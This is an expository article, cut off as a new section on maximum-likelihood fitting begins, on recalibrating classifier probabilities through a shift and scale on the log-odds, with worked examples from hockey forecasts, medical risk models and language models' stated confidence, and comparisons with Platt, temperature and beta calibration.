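# Recalibrating classifier confidence with a shift and a scale on the log-odds, and what it cannot fix

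## Calibration, discrimination and the log-odds scale

A probabilistic classifier gives each case a probability that some event happens, such as a patient having a disease or rain falling tomorrow. This probability is called the score, written p. The classifier can be a statistical model, a neural network or a person. People act on scores, so it matters whether events happen as often as the scores imply, and frequently they do not. Recalibration changes the scores without changing the classifier, by applying one fixed rule to every score. A common rule uses two numbers, a multiplier and a constant, which it applies to a transformed version of the score called the log-odds.

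In *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, Guthrie and Franck (2024) used the probabilities of a home win that the news site FiveThirtyEight published before each of the 868 regular-season National Hockey League games in 2020–21. These probabilities, the scores in this example, ranged from 0.26 to 0.78. The home team won 53% of the games, which is the base rate. For comparison, Guthrie and Franck created a second forecaster by drawing random numbers from the same range, without using any information about the teams.

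A language model produces the same kind of score when asked for the probability that its answer is correct, or that it will find one. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving, with a probability for each. An audit found that 87 were well posed and still open when the model gave its scores. The mean score was 0.617, and the model resolved 9 of the 87, a rate of 0.103. Resolving nine open conjectures is a remarkable mathematical result, but the model's forecasts were much too high.

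### Two ways for scores to go wrong

Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the cases with a score of 0.7 turn out positive. Miscalibrated scores can be too high everywhere or too low everywhere. They can also be overconfident, meaning too extreme, as when home teams with a score of 0.9 win only 75% of their games and those with a score of 0.1 win 25%. Underconfident scores are closer to the middle than the real frequencies are.

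Researchers use looser vocabulary for a model's confidence in its own answers. They usually call a model overconfident whenever its mean confidence exceeds its share of right answers, whichever fault causes the gap. In this sense, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found eleven models from 2024 and 2025 overconfident on the whole, with an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. On the hardest questions of a test about human lifespans, the models' stated confidence was 34.2% where the true probability was 9.6%, but most of the models were underconfident on easy science trivia. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that two newer models, both GPT-6, were also overconfident when they judged whether texts contained hallucinations, with confidence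 0.16 and 0.18 above their accuracy.

Discrimination is a different property. It is how well the scores separate the cases where the event happens from the cases where it does not, and only the order of the scores counts. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some authors write AUROC). Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave it a plain reading in medical terms, as the chance that a randomly chosen diseased subject gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. With ties counting half,

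AUC = P(score of a positive case > score of a negative case) + ½ P(the two scores are equal).

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Khaitan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.714. The 9 solved and 78 unsolved conjectures make 702 pairs, so the solved problem had the higher score in about 501 of them. With only nine solved conjectures, the standard error is about 0.10 by the usual approximate formula, but the ranking is probably still better than guessing. FiveThirtyEight's AUC was 0.65, and the AUC for the random numbers was 0.51.

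The two properties come apart completely in the following invented example, with 100 games and 53 home wins.

| Forecaster | Score for each of the 53 wins | Score for each of the 47 losses | Calibrated? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the base rate | 0.53 | 0.53 | Yes: 53% of the games at 0.53 are wins | 0.5 |
| Ranks perfectly | 0.95 | 0.85 | No: none of the games at 0.85 are wins | 1 |

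The base-rate forecaster is calibrated but useless for telling games apart, and relabelling its scores can't help because every game gets the same one. The perfect ranker's probabilities are badly wrong, but relabelling can correct them, since anyone who has seen enough outcomes can read 0.95 as "win" and 0.85 as "loss" and always be right.

Real forecasters differ less starkly, but two can still discriminate about equally well and differ in calibration, or the reverse. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers tested on two million British patients. Their AUCs were almost identical, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But Framingham overestimated risk. With treatment starting at a predicted risk of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, against 110 for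 the well-calibrated QRISK2. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in Italian football, where a statistical model and the betting market had nearly the same calibration error, but the market forecast better because its probabilities were sharper.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To see miscalibration, an analyst sorts the cases into bins by score and plots, for each bin, the observed frequency of the event against the mean score. This is a reliability diagram. Calibrated scores give points on or near the diagonal, and points below it mark bins whose scores are too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the picture into one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its size:

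ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) |ȳₖ − p̄ₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of cases in bin k, n the total, p̄ₖ the mean score in the bin and ȳₖ the share of its cases that turned out positive. The conjectures fall into five bins:

| Score | Problems | Mean score | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
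| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

Multiplying each bin's gap by its number of problems, adding the results and dividing by 87 gives an ECE of 0.513. Up to rounding, this equals the difference between the mean score and the success rate, 0.617 − 0.103, as it always does when every bin errs in the same direction. When some bins are too high and others too low, the ECE exceeds the difference of the means. Because the ECE adds up absolute gaps, it doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, so Michael and colleagues reported overconfidence separately.

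The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, computed it for GPT-5.2's stated confidence on a set of multiple-choice questions. With the same answers and confidences, they got 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty, but 0.051 with ten bins of equal *size*. Language models make this problem worse because they favour a few round numbers, so moving a bin edge past 0.95 can shift a large share of the cases into a different bin. Reliability diagrams have the same problem. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 92 rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three diagrams look as if they came from different forecasters.

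No number of bins is right in general. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes a trade-off in which a few wide bins can average out opposite errors, while many narrow bins hold so few cases that their frequencies are mostly noise. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the binned ECE can be above or below the true calibration error in a finite sample. Small differences in ECE between two classifiers therefore deserve little weight, particularly when the bins differ.

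A more serious objection to ECE, unrelated to binning, is that a forecaster who always states the base rate gets a perfect score of zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a language model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer also has perfect ECE, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

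### Log loss and the Brier score

Two other measures work case by case and need no bins. Let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then

log loss = −(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

Log loss is the average, over cases, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the observed outcome. Minimising it is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard way to choose the shift and scale in a recalibration. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better for both, and both are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty only by stating the true probability.

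In the invented example, the forecaster who always says 0.53 has a log loss of 0.691 and a Brier score of 0.249. The two measures treat confident mistakes very differently. A score of 0.99 for an event that fails to happen gets a Brier penalty of 0.98, where the maximum is 1, and a log loss of 4.6. If the score were exactly 1, the log loss would be infinite. This is a practical problem with language models. Dai and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those, so its log loss is infinite unless someone first lowers those scores slightly.

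The meteorologist Glenn Brier devised the Brier score for weather forecasts. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) works through ten forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. They scored 0.19, where a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42. These figures are twice the modern ones because Brier counted the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain". He showed that a forecaster who cannot tell one day from another does best by stating the base rate, and he warned that agreement between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show that forecasts are useful.

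That warning has an exact form. The Brier score splits into three terms, a result that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(p̄ₖ − ȳₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/n)(ȳₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

where ȳ is the base rate. The opening term is the reliability error, the squared distance from the diagonal of the reliability diagram. The middle term is resolution, or how far the frequencies in the bins spread around the base rate; it carries a minus sign because more of it is better. What remains is uncertainty, which depends only on the base rate and is beyond the forecaster's control. In the table below, the real and random hockey rows come from Guthrie and Franck, and the terms for the conjectures follow from the five bins above.

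| Forecasts | Reliability error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey, always 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| Hockey, invented perfect ranker | 0.341 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.341 |
| Hockey, FiveThirtyEight | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.249 | 0.236 |
| Hockey, random numbers | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.249 | 0.267 |
| Conjectures, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 0.267 | 0.010 | 0.093 | 0.351 |

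About three quarters of the language model's Brier score of 0.351 is reliability error. That score is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 0.5 every time, and far worse than the 0.093 from a constant forecast of 0.103, though nobody knew in advance to use 0.103. FiveThirtyEight's forecasts had almost no reliability error to remove. Their modest improvement over the base rate comes from resolution, and hockey is evidently hard to predict.

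The terms in the bottom row add up to 0.350, not 0.351. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert explains that such mismatches arise because the decomposition treats every case in a bin as if it had the bin's mean score, so any variation within the bin leaves a remainder. He also gives the terms a more useful meaning. Reliability error is how much the Brier score would drop if each score were replaced by the frequency observed for it, and resolution is how much lower the Brier score of these corrected scores would be than that of always predicting the base rate. The same construction works for any proper score, including log loss, and *Calibration in Context* (2026) uses it and calls the terms miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty.

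Recalibration therefore targets the reliability error. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert write that statistical correction can in principle always enforce reliability but cannot improve resolution. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, recalibrating the stated confidence of four language models cut their ECE from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. Their AUC was weak to begin with, between 0.53 and 0.60, and a correction that preserves the order of the scores cannot raise it.

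ECE alone can therefore be a poor basis for choosing between confidence signals. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared a model's stated confidence, after calibration, with the agreement among ten answers sampled from the model, using the same 842 questions for both. Stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), mostly because it clustered near the base rate, but agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

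### Odds and log-odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p). The log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = log(p/(1 − p))

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/9 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

On the log-odds scale, a probability of 0.5 is at zero, and 0.1 and 0.9 are equally far from it on either side. If the forecaster gives probabilities for home losses instead of home wins, every log-odds value changes sign. The scale has no ends, since probabilities of 0 and 1 lie at minus and plus infinity.

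Going from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.20 units of log-odds, and going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.40, although the first raises the probability by 40 percentage points and the second by only 9. Starting at 0.5 and adding one unit at a time gives probabilities of 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98. Each step raises the probability by less than the one before, but multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 2.72. The gap between 0.9 and 0.99 matters because it is the difference between one failure in ten and one in a hundred.

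Correcting scores on the log-odds scale keeps them between 0 and 1. Adding 0.1 directly to a score of 0.95 gives 1.05, which is not a probability. But the log-odds L can be shifted or multiplied by any number, and the result still converts back to a probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)). Adding a constant to the log-odds also moves middling scores a lot and extreme scores a little, which is often what a biased set of scores needs.

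### Why corrections need held-out cases

An analyst cannot learn a correction from the cases used to train the classifier, because the classifier's scores look better on those cases than they are. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a model too flexible for its data fits the noise as well as the pattern. Its predictions match the outcomes of the training patients well, but for new patients they are too extreme, too high for those at high risk and too low for those at low risk. A correction learned from the training patients would therefore change little, and predictions for new patients would remain overconfident. The analyst needs a fitting set, which consists of cases with known outcomes that were not used in training.

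The correction can also overfit. Suppose someone recalibrated GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra by replacing each score with the frequency observed in its bin. The top bin holds one conjecture, which the model failed to resolve, so every future problem with a score of 0.9 would get a probability of zero. Testing the correction on the cases that produced it would not expose the mistake, because the corrected probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly on those cases, so a third batch is needed for testing. Ghosh and colleagues divided each block of 500 questions into 300 for training, 100 for calibration and 100 for testing. A hundred cases are not many for estimating a separate frequency in each of ten or fifteen bins, but they give much more reliable estimates when the correction has only two numbers to estimate.

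## The shift-and-scale map and its close relatives

The two-number correction multiplies the log-odds of a score by a number a and then adds a number b. If p is the original score and q the corrected one,

logit(q) = a · logit(p) + b

where logit(p) is the log-odds of p. The multiplier a is the scale, the constant b is the shift, and both are the same for every score. On a graph with log-odds on both axes, the map is a straight line with slope a and intercept b.

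Taking the exponential of both sides turns log-odds into odds. The new odds, q/(1 − q), equal e^b times the old odds raised to the power a. With d standing for e^b, solving for q gives

q = d·p^a / (d·p^a + (1 − p)^a)

Guthrie and Franck call this second form linear log odds (LLO) recalibration, and write δ for d and γ for a. A shift of zero makes d equal to 1, so the map leaves probabilities unchanged when a = 1 and b = 0, or δ = γ = 1 in their notation.

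Suppose a = 0.5, b = −1 and the score is 0.9. The log-odds of the score are 2.20. Halving them gives 1.10, and subtracting 1 leaves 0.10, which converts back to a probability of 0.52. In the odds form, the score has odds of 9. Taking the square root gives 3, and dividing by e (about 2.72) gives odds of 1.10, which is the same probability.

### What the scale and the shift do

The table gives the corrected value of five scores under nine settings. Its last column is the score that each setting leaves alone.

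| a | b | 0.1 becomes | 0.3 becomes | 0.5 becomes | 0.7 becomes | 0.9 becomes | Unchanged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.109 | 0.194 | 0.269 | 0.360 | 0.525 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.396 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.640 | 0.731 | 0.806 | 0.891 | 0.881 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.039 | 0.136 | 0.269 | 0.462 | 0.768 | none |
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.900 | all |
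| 1 | 1 | 0.232 | 0.538 | 0.731 | 0.864 | 0.961 | none |
| 2 | −1 | 0.005 | 0.063 | 0.269 | 0.667 | 0.968 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.155 | 0.500 | 0.845 | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.333 | 0.731 | 0.937 | 0.995 | 0.269 |

With b = 0, the scale moves scores towards or away from one half. Setting a = 0.5 exactly corrects the overconfident hockey scores described earlier, where teams at 0.9 won 75% of their games and teams at 0.1 won 25%. Doubling the log-odds has the opposite effect and suits an underconfident forecaster. With a = 1, the shift raises or lowers every score.

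Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, give the usual reading of the two numbers: a is between 0 and 1 for overconfident scores and above 1 for underconfident ones, while b is positive for scores biased towards 0 and negative for scores biased towards 1. The reading of b is reliable only when a is close to 1. In the top row of the table, b is negative, yet a score of 0.1 goes up slightly, because halving its log-odds raises it to 0.25 and the shift only partly reverses that increase. Strictly, b gives the correction at a score of 0.5, where the log-odds are zero and scaling has no effect, so the middle column depends on b alone.

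A better way to see the two numbers together is to ask which score the map leaves unchanged. Write L for its log-odds. The score stays put if L = aL + b, so L(1 − a) = b, and

L = b/(1 − a)

as long as a is not 1. Call this value L*. Subtracting L* from both sides of the map gives

logit(q) − L* = a · (logit(p) − L*)

The map therefore multiplies each score's distance from L* by a. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, every score moves halfway to 0.881 in log-odds, so 0.9 hardly changes and 0.1 rises to 0.475.

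Suppose a rare disease affects 5% of patients and a classifier's scores for it are overconfident. Pulling the scores towards one half would lower the high ones but raise the low ones far too much. Pulling them towards 5% makes more sense, and with a = 0.5 this requires a shift of b = −1.47. A negative b in such a case does not mean the original scores were too high on average.

When a = 1 and b is not zero, every score except 0 and 1 moves in the same direction.

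Applying a map with scale a₁ and shift b₁, then another with scale a₂ and shift b₂, is the same as applying a single map with scale a₁a₂ and shift a₂b₁ + b₂. Recalibrating the recalibrated scores with the same method therefore adds no flexibility.

### Zero and negative scales, and scores of 0 and 1

When a = 0, the original score has no effect and every case gets the same probability, e^b/(1 + e^b). If b is the log-odds of the base rate, that probability is the base rate, so the forecasts are calibrated but useless for telling cases apart. A scale close to zero is therefore a bad sign about a classifier, even if the corrected scores look excellent on a reliability diagram.

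Any positive a keeps the scores in their original order, so the AUC doesn't change. A negative a reverses the order and turns an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7. Researchers disagree about whether to allow this. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, accept only positive values because they regard a correction that changes the order as creating a different risk model. Gupta and Ramdas allow negative values for a classifier whose predictions have become mostly the opposite of the true labels. They simulated this by training a classifier on a repeating pattern and letting the inputs drift out of the training range until accuracy fell to 23.6%. Continually refitting the map reversed the predictions and raised accuracy to 87.8%. Classifiers that wrong are unusual, though, and if the AUC is near 0.5 and the fitting set is small, a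 negative a is more likely to be noise than a real reversal.

For any shift and any positive scale, the map leaves scores of exactly 0 and 1 unchanged. It would therefore not correct Gemini 3.1 Pro's many scores of 100%, about a fifth of which were for wrong answers. How far the analyst lowers such scores beforehand affects the result, since 0.99 has log-odds of 4.60 and 0.999 has 6.91.

The map also depends on which outcome counts as the event. Guthrie and Franck warn that the corrected probability of the non-event is 1 − q, which differs from the value the same map gives for 1 − p. With a = 1 and b = 1, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.538 and a score of 0.7 becomes 0.864. If those scores were a team's chances of winning and losing, the corrected chances would add up to 1.40. Swapping the outcomes reverses the sign of every log-odds value, so the sign of b has to change too. With b = −1, the 0.7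 becomes 0.462, and the total is 1.

### One map under several names

Mishra and colleagues call the method logistic recalibration and describe it as the most prominent recalibration method for risk models. They credit it to the statistician David Cox, who proposed it in 1958 to check whether predicted probabilities agreed with yes-or-no outcomes. Stevens and Poppe (2020) report in *Validation of clinical prediction models* that Cox called the slope a measure of "spread" and did not use the word "calibration". A slope above 1 meant the predictions varied too little, and a slope below 1 meant they varied too much.

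Medical researchers now call a the calibration slope and b the calibration intercept. Stevens and Poppe could not find where the name "calibration slope" came from, and they would like it dropped because the slope alone does not measure calibration. For example, a model that needs the correction in the table row with a = 1 and b = 1 has a perfect slope, but events it scores at 0.5 happen 73% of the time. Of 33 medical validation papers from 2016 and 2017 that reported the slope, 17 gave it as their only measure of calibration.

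Psychologists were already using the same formula in the 1990s to describe how people perceive probabilities, and Guthrie and Franck cite a 1999 paper by Gonzalez and Wu. Here p is the real probability and q is the weight a person gives it. Someone who treats a 1% chance as larger than it is, and a 99% chance as smaller, has a scale below 1. Pooled forecasts combine many people's probabilities for one event, and from 2014 onwards several groups of forecasting researchers used the map to make them more or less extreme.

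Machine learning has its own route to the map, through support vector machines. These classifiers output a number f whose sign gives the predicted class, but f can be any size and is not a probability. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, trained the classifier as usual and then fitted an S-shaped curve from its outputs to probabilities. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, write the curve as

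P(positive) = 1/(1 + exp(A·f + B))

The log-odds of this probability are −A·f − B, so apart from the signs, Platt's formula is the shift-and-scale map with f in place of logit(p). Platt could have trained a classifier to produce probabilities directly, but that classifier would not have been sparse like a support vector machine, whose predictions depend on only some of the training cases.

### Platt scaling on raw probabilities

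Many classifiers already output probabilities, and "Platt scaling" then has two meanings. Gupta and Ramdas convert the score to log-odds before fitting the curve, which gives exactly the shift-and-scale map. Other researchers put the probability itself into Platt's formula, and this gives a different method:

logit(q) = a · p + b

Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, identified the flaw in the second version, which is that no choice of a and b leaves the scores unchanged. That would require logit(p) = a·p + b for every p, but as p goes from 0 to 1, logit(p) runs from minus infinity to plus infinity while the right-hand side only runs from b to a + b. Fitting the curve to a perfectly calibrated classifier therefore makes it worse.

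The damage can be considerable. With a = 5.49 and b = −2.75, scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 stay the same, but 0.7 becomes 0.75 and 0.99 becomes 0.94. That last change raises the probability of the other class from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 16.

The shape of Platt's curve also causes trouble. With a positive a, the curve is flat near the ends and steepest where q is one half, which suits scores that are too close to the middle. But some classifiers, such as AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, often give scores too near 0 and 1. Correcting those scores takes a curve that is steep at the ends and flatter in between, which is the shape of the shift-and-scale map whenever a is between 0 and 1. In *Beyond sigmoids* (2017), a longer paper by the same three authors, applying Platt's curve to raw probabilities raised both the log loss and the Brier score of an AdaBoost classifier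 on one dataset and of a fairly well calibrated classifier of another type on a second.

None of this is a problem for Platt's original use, because the output of a support vector machine is not a probability and there are no calibrated scores for the curve to distort. But readers can infer little about the shift-and-scale map from a bad result for "Platt scaling" until they know which inputs the formula was given.

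### Temperature scaling has no shift

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number T, the temperature:

logit(q) = logit(p)/T

Temperature scaling is the shift-and-scale map with a = 1/T and b = 0, where T is the temperature. A temperature above 1 reduces overconfidence. The log-odds keep their sign, so no score crosses one half and the predicted classes stay the same. Estimating only one number helps when the fitting set is small, and leaving out the shift does no harm if the scores are too extreme by a similar amount on both sides of one half.

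It does a great deal of harm when a model is overconfident about its own answers. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proved that temperature scaling cannot calibrate a model if all its scores exceed one half and its accuracy is below one half. The proof is short:

1. Every score p is above 1/2, so logit(p) is positive.
2. Dividing a positive number by a positive T leaves it positive, so every corrected score q is also above 1/2.
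3. The mean corrected score is therefore above 1/2, whatever the temperature.
4. Calibrated scores have a mean equal to the accuracy, which is below 1/2. The corrected scores are not calibrated.

The argument also shows how large the error must be. The ECE is never smaller than the difference between the mean score and the accuracy, so

ECE ≥ mean(q) − accuracy > 1/2 − accuracy

for any choice of bins. Raising the temperature brings every q closer to one half and the error closer to this floor, but never down to it. Shen also tested small language models, and eight of the 22 combinations of model and task ended up within about one percentage point of the floor.

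For example, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra gave each of the open conjectures in geometric analysis a score of at least 0.5 and resolved 10.3% of them. Any temperature leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and keeps higher scores above 0.5, so the corrected scores would still average at least 0.5. Temperature scaling could therefore lower the ECE from 0.513 to 0.397 at best.

A shift deals with this easily. Keep a = 1 and choose b so that the mean corrected score equals the success rate, which takes b = −2.78. Treating each problem as if it had the mean score of its bin gives these results:

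| Original score | Mean score before | Mean score after | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 0.525 | 0.064 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 0.621 | 0.092 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 0.724 | 0.140 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 0.825 | 0.226 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 0.900 | 0.359 | 0.000 |

The ECE over the same groups of problems falls to about 0.04. This overstates how well the correction works, because b was fitted to the same outcomes used to evaluate it, and only nine of them are successes. But overfitting doesn't explain the size of the improvement. The model's scores were mostly wrong in their overall level, which temperature scaling cannot change.

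The impossibility result concerns a single probability for a yes-or-no event, such as "this answer is correct". The floor of one half does not apply to a neural network with ten output classes, because a high temperature can pull the probability of its top class down towards one tenth.

### Beta calibration treats the two ends separately

The shift-and-scale map uses the same power for p and for 1 − p. Kull and colleagues proposed a version with a separate power for each, which they call beta calibration. Using u and v for the powers and c for the constant,

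logit(q) = u · log(p) − v · log(1 − p) + c

If u and v both equal a, the first two terms combine into a · logit(p), and setting c = b gives the shift-and-scale map again. Kull and colleagues prove the equivalence and conclude from it that ordinary logistic regression software can fit either version.

Separate powers matter when a classifier is overconfident at only one end. Near p = 0, log(1 − p) is almost zero and the corrected log-odds depend on u; near p = 1, log(p) is almost zero and they depend on v. With u = 1, v = 0.5 and c = 0, a score of 0.01 stays at 0.01 but a score of 0.99 drops to 0.91. The two-number map has one slope for the whole scale, so it can match these two values only by turning 0.5 into about 0.24, whereas the beta version gives 0.41.

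The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1 and has a density at p proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). Suppose the scores of positive cases follow a beta distribution with parameters α₁ and β₁, and the scores of negative cases follow one with parameters α₀ and β₀. The ratio of the first density to the second is then proportional to p^u / (1 − p)^v, where u = α₁ − α₀ and v = β₀ − β₁. The exponents u and v are equal when α₁ + β₁ = α₀ + β₀. This happens, for instance, when the two distributions are mirror images of each other, as they might be for a classifier that makes the same kinds of mistakes on both classes.

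| Method | Corrected log-odds | Numbers to fit | Can leave all scores unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | logit(p)/T | 1 | Yes, with T = 1 |
| Platt scaling on raw probabilities | a·p + b | 2 | No |
| Shift-and-scale map | a·logit(p) + b | 2 | Yes, with a = 1 and b = 0 |
| Beta calibration | u·log(p) − v·log(1 − p) + c | 3 | Yes, with u = v = 1 and c = 0 |

### When a straight line is exactly right

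In some situations the straight line is the correct map and not only a convenient choice, which helps explain why a shift and a scale are so often enough.

Double counting is one error that a shift and a scale can correct. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats every feature of a case as independent evidence. Kull and colleagues consider the case where it has k copies of the same informative feature. It counts the same evidence k times, so its scores are too extreme. If the two classes are equally common, the classifier multiplies the correct log-odds by k, and setting a = 1/k and b = 0 corrects every score exactly.

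Their example extends to unequal classes. Let B be the log-odds of the base rate and L the correct log-odds for a case. The evidence moves the log-odds from B to L, a distance of L − B, and the classifier covers that distance k times, so its score satisfies logit(p) = B + k(L − B). Solving for L gives

L = (1/k) · logit(p) + (1 − 1/k) · B

which is the map with a = 1/k and b = (1 − 1/k)B. The unchanged score, b/(1 − a), is the base rate itself. With a base rate of 10% and three copies of the feature, a patient whose correct risk is 0.3 gets a score of 0.86, and one whose correct risk is 0.05 gets 0.012. A scale of 1/3 and a shift of −1.46 recover both. Temperature scaling would fail here too, because it pulls scores towards one half when they should go back towards 10%.

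The more general case involves normal distributions. Kull and colleagues work it out for Platt's curve with equally common classes, and the same steps apply to log-odds and any base rate. Write x for the log-odds of a score. Suppose that x follows a normal distribution with mean μ₁ among the positive cases and μ₀ among the negative cases, and that both distributions have the same variance σ². Let π be the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the true odds that a case with log-odds x is positive are the base-rate odds times the ratio of the two densities at x. Taking logarithms,

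true log-odds = log(π/(1 − π)) + [(x − μ₀)² − (x − μ₁)²]/(2σ²)

Expanding the squares produces x² twice, with opposite signs, so it cancels. What remains is a straight line in x, with

a = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²

b = log(π/(1 − π)) − (μ₁² − μ₀²)/(2σ²)

For example, suppose the means are 1.5 and −0.5, the standard deviation is 2, and the classes are equally common. Then a = 2/4 = 0.5 and b = −2/8 = −0.25, so a score of 0.9 should be corrected to 0.70.

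The scale a is the gap between the class means divided by the variance within each class, so a is 1 when the gap equals the variance. When the variance is larger than the gap, a is below 1 and the scores are overconfident, meaning they are more spread out than their ability to separate the classes justifies.

It also explains a finding by Stevens and Poppe, who examined a model for deep-vein thrombosis that other researchers had tested on twelve sets of patients. The slope had a correlation of 0.95 with the AUC, but only 0.016 with the ratio of expected to observed cases, which measures whether predictions are too high or too low overall. Under the normal assumption, the AUC depends on (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ. In the example above, the AUC is 0.76. Halving the gap between the means, with the same standard deviation, halves a to 0.25 and lowers the AUC to 0.64. So if a model's scores are about equally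 spread in every hospital but separate the patients better in some than in others, the slope and the AUC will rise and fall together.

Normal distributions are sufficient but not necessary for a straight line. *Beyond sigmoids* points out that Platt's curve depends only on the ratio of the two distributions, and other pairs can have the same ratio. The mirror-image beta distributions are one such pair.

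### Unequal variances bend the line

If the positive cases have variance σ₁² and the negative cases σ₀², the x² terms no longer cancel. The true log-odds become

log(π/(1 − π)) + log(σ₀/σ₁) + (x − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²) − (x − μ₁)²/(2σ₁²)

and the coefficient of x² is ½(1/σ₀² − 1/σ₁²). The graph is now a parabola, so there is a point at which it turns back:

x = (μ₀/σ₀² − μ₁/σ₁²)/(1/σ₀² − 1/σ₁²)

Beyond that point, more extreme scores go with less extreme frequencies. This happens among the low scores if the positive cases are more spread out than the negative ones. If the negative cases are more spread out, it happens among the high scores, and the classifier's most confident predictions are less reliable than its fairly confident ones.

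Suppose the classes are equally common, with means of 1 and −1, and the standard deviation is 2 for positive cases and 1 for negative ones.

| Score | Log-odds of score | True frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.047 | −3 | 0.333 |
| 0.159 | −1.67 | 0.204 |
| 0.500 | 0 | 0.421 |
| 0.731 | 1 | 0.787 |
| 0.953 | 3 | 0.999 |

The frequency is lowest at a score of 0.159 and rises again as the score falls further. A real classifier could behave like this if it gave very low scores to a minority of positive cases, such as patients with an unusual form of a disease. No choice of a and b reproduces this pattern, because the map rises everywhere, falls everywhere or is flat. Gupta and Ramdas point out that Platt scaling must therefore fail on some data, even when the data do not change over time.

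How much this matters depends on how many cases lie beyond the turning point. In the example, about 17% do, but only 2.3% have scores below 0.047, where the true frequency is more than seven times the score. If the standard deviations were 1.1 and 1 instead of 2 and 1, the turning point would be at log-odds of −10.5, a score of about 0.00003. Hardly any cases would score that low, and the curve would be close to straight over the scores that occur.

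## Fitting the two numbers by maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood chooses the a and b that make the outcomes in the fitting set most probable. It assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed. The formulas for a and b under normal distributions need the mean and variance of the log-odds in each class, and they fail if the distributions have other shapes.

### The likelihood is a logistic regression

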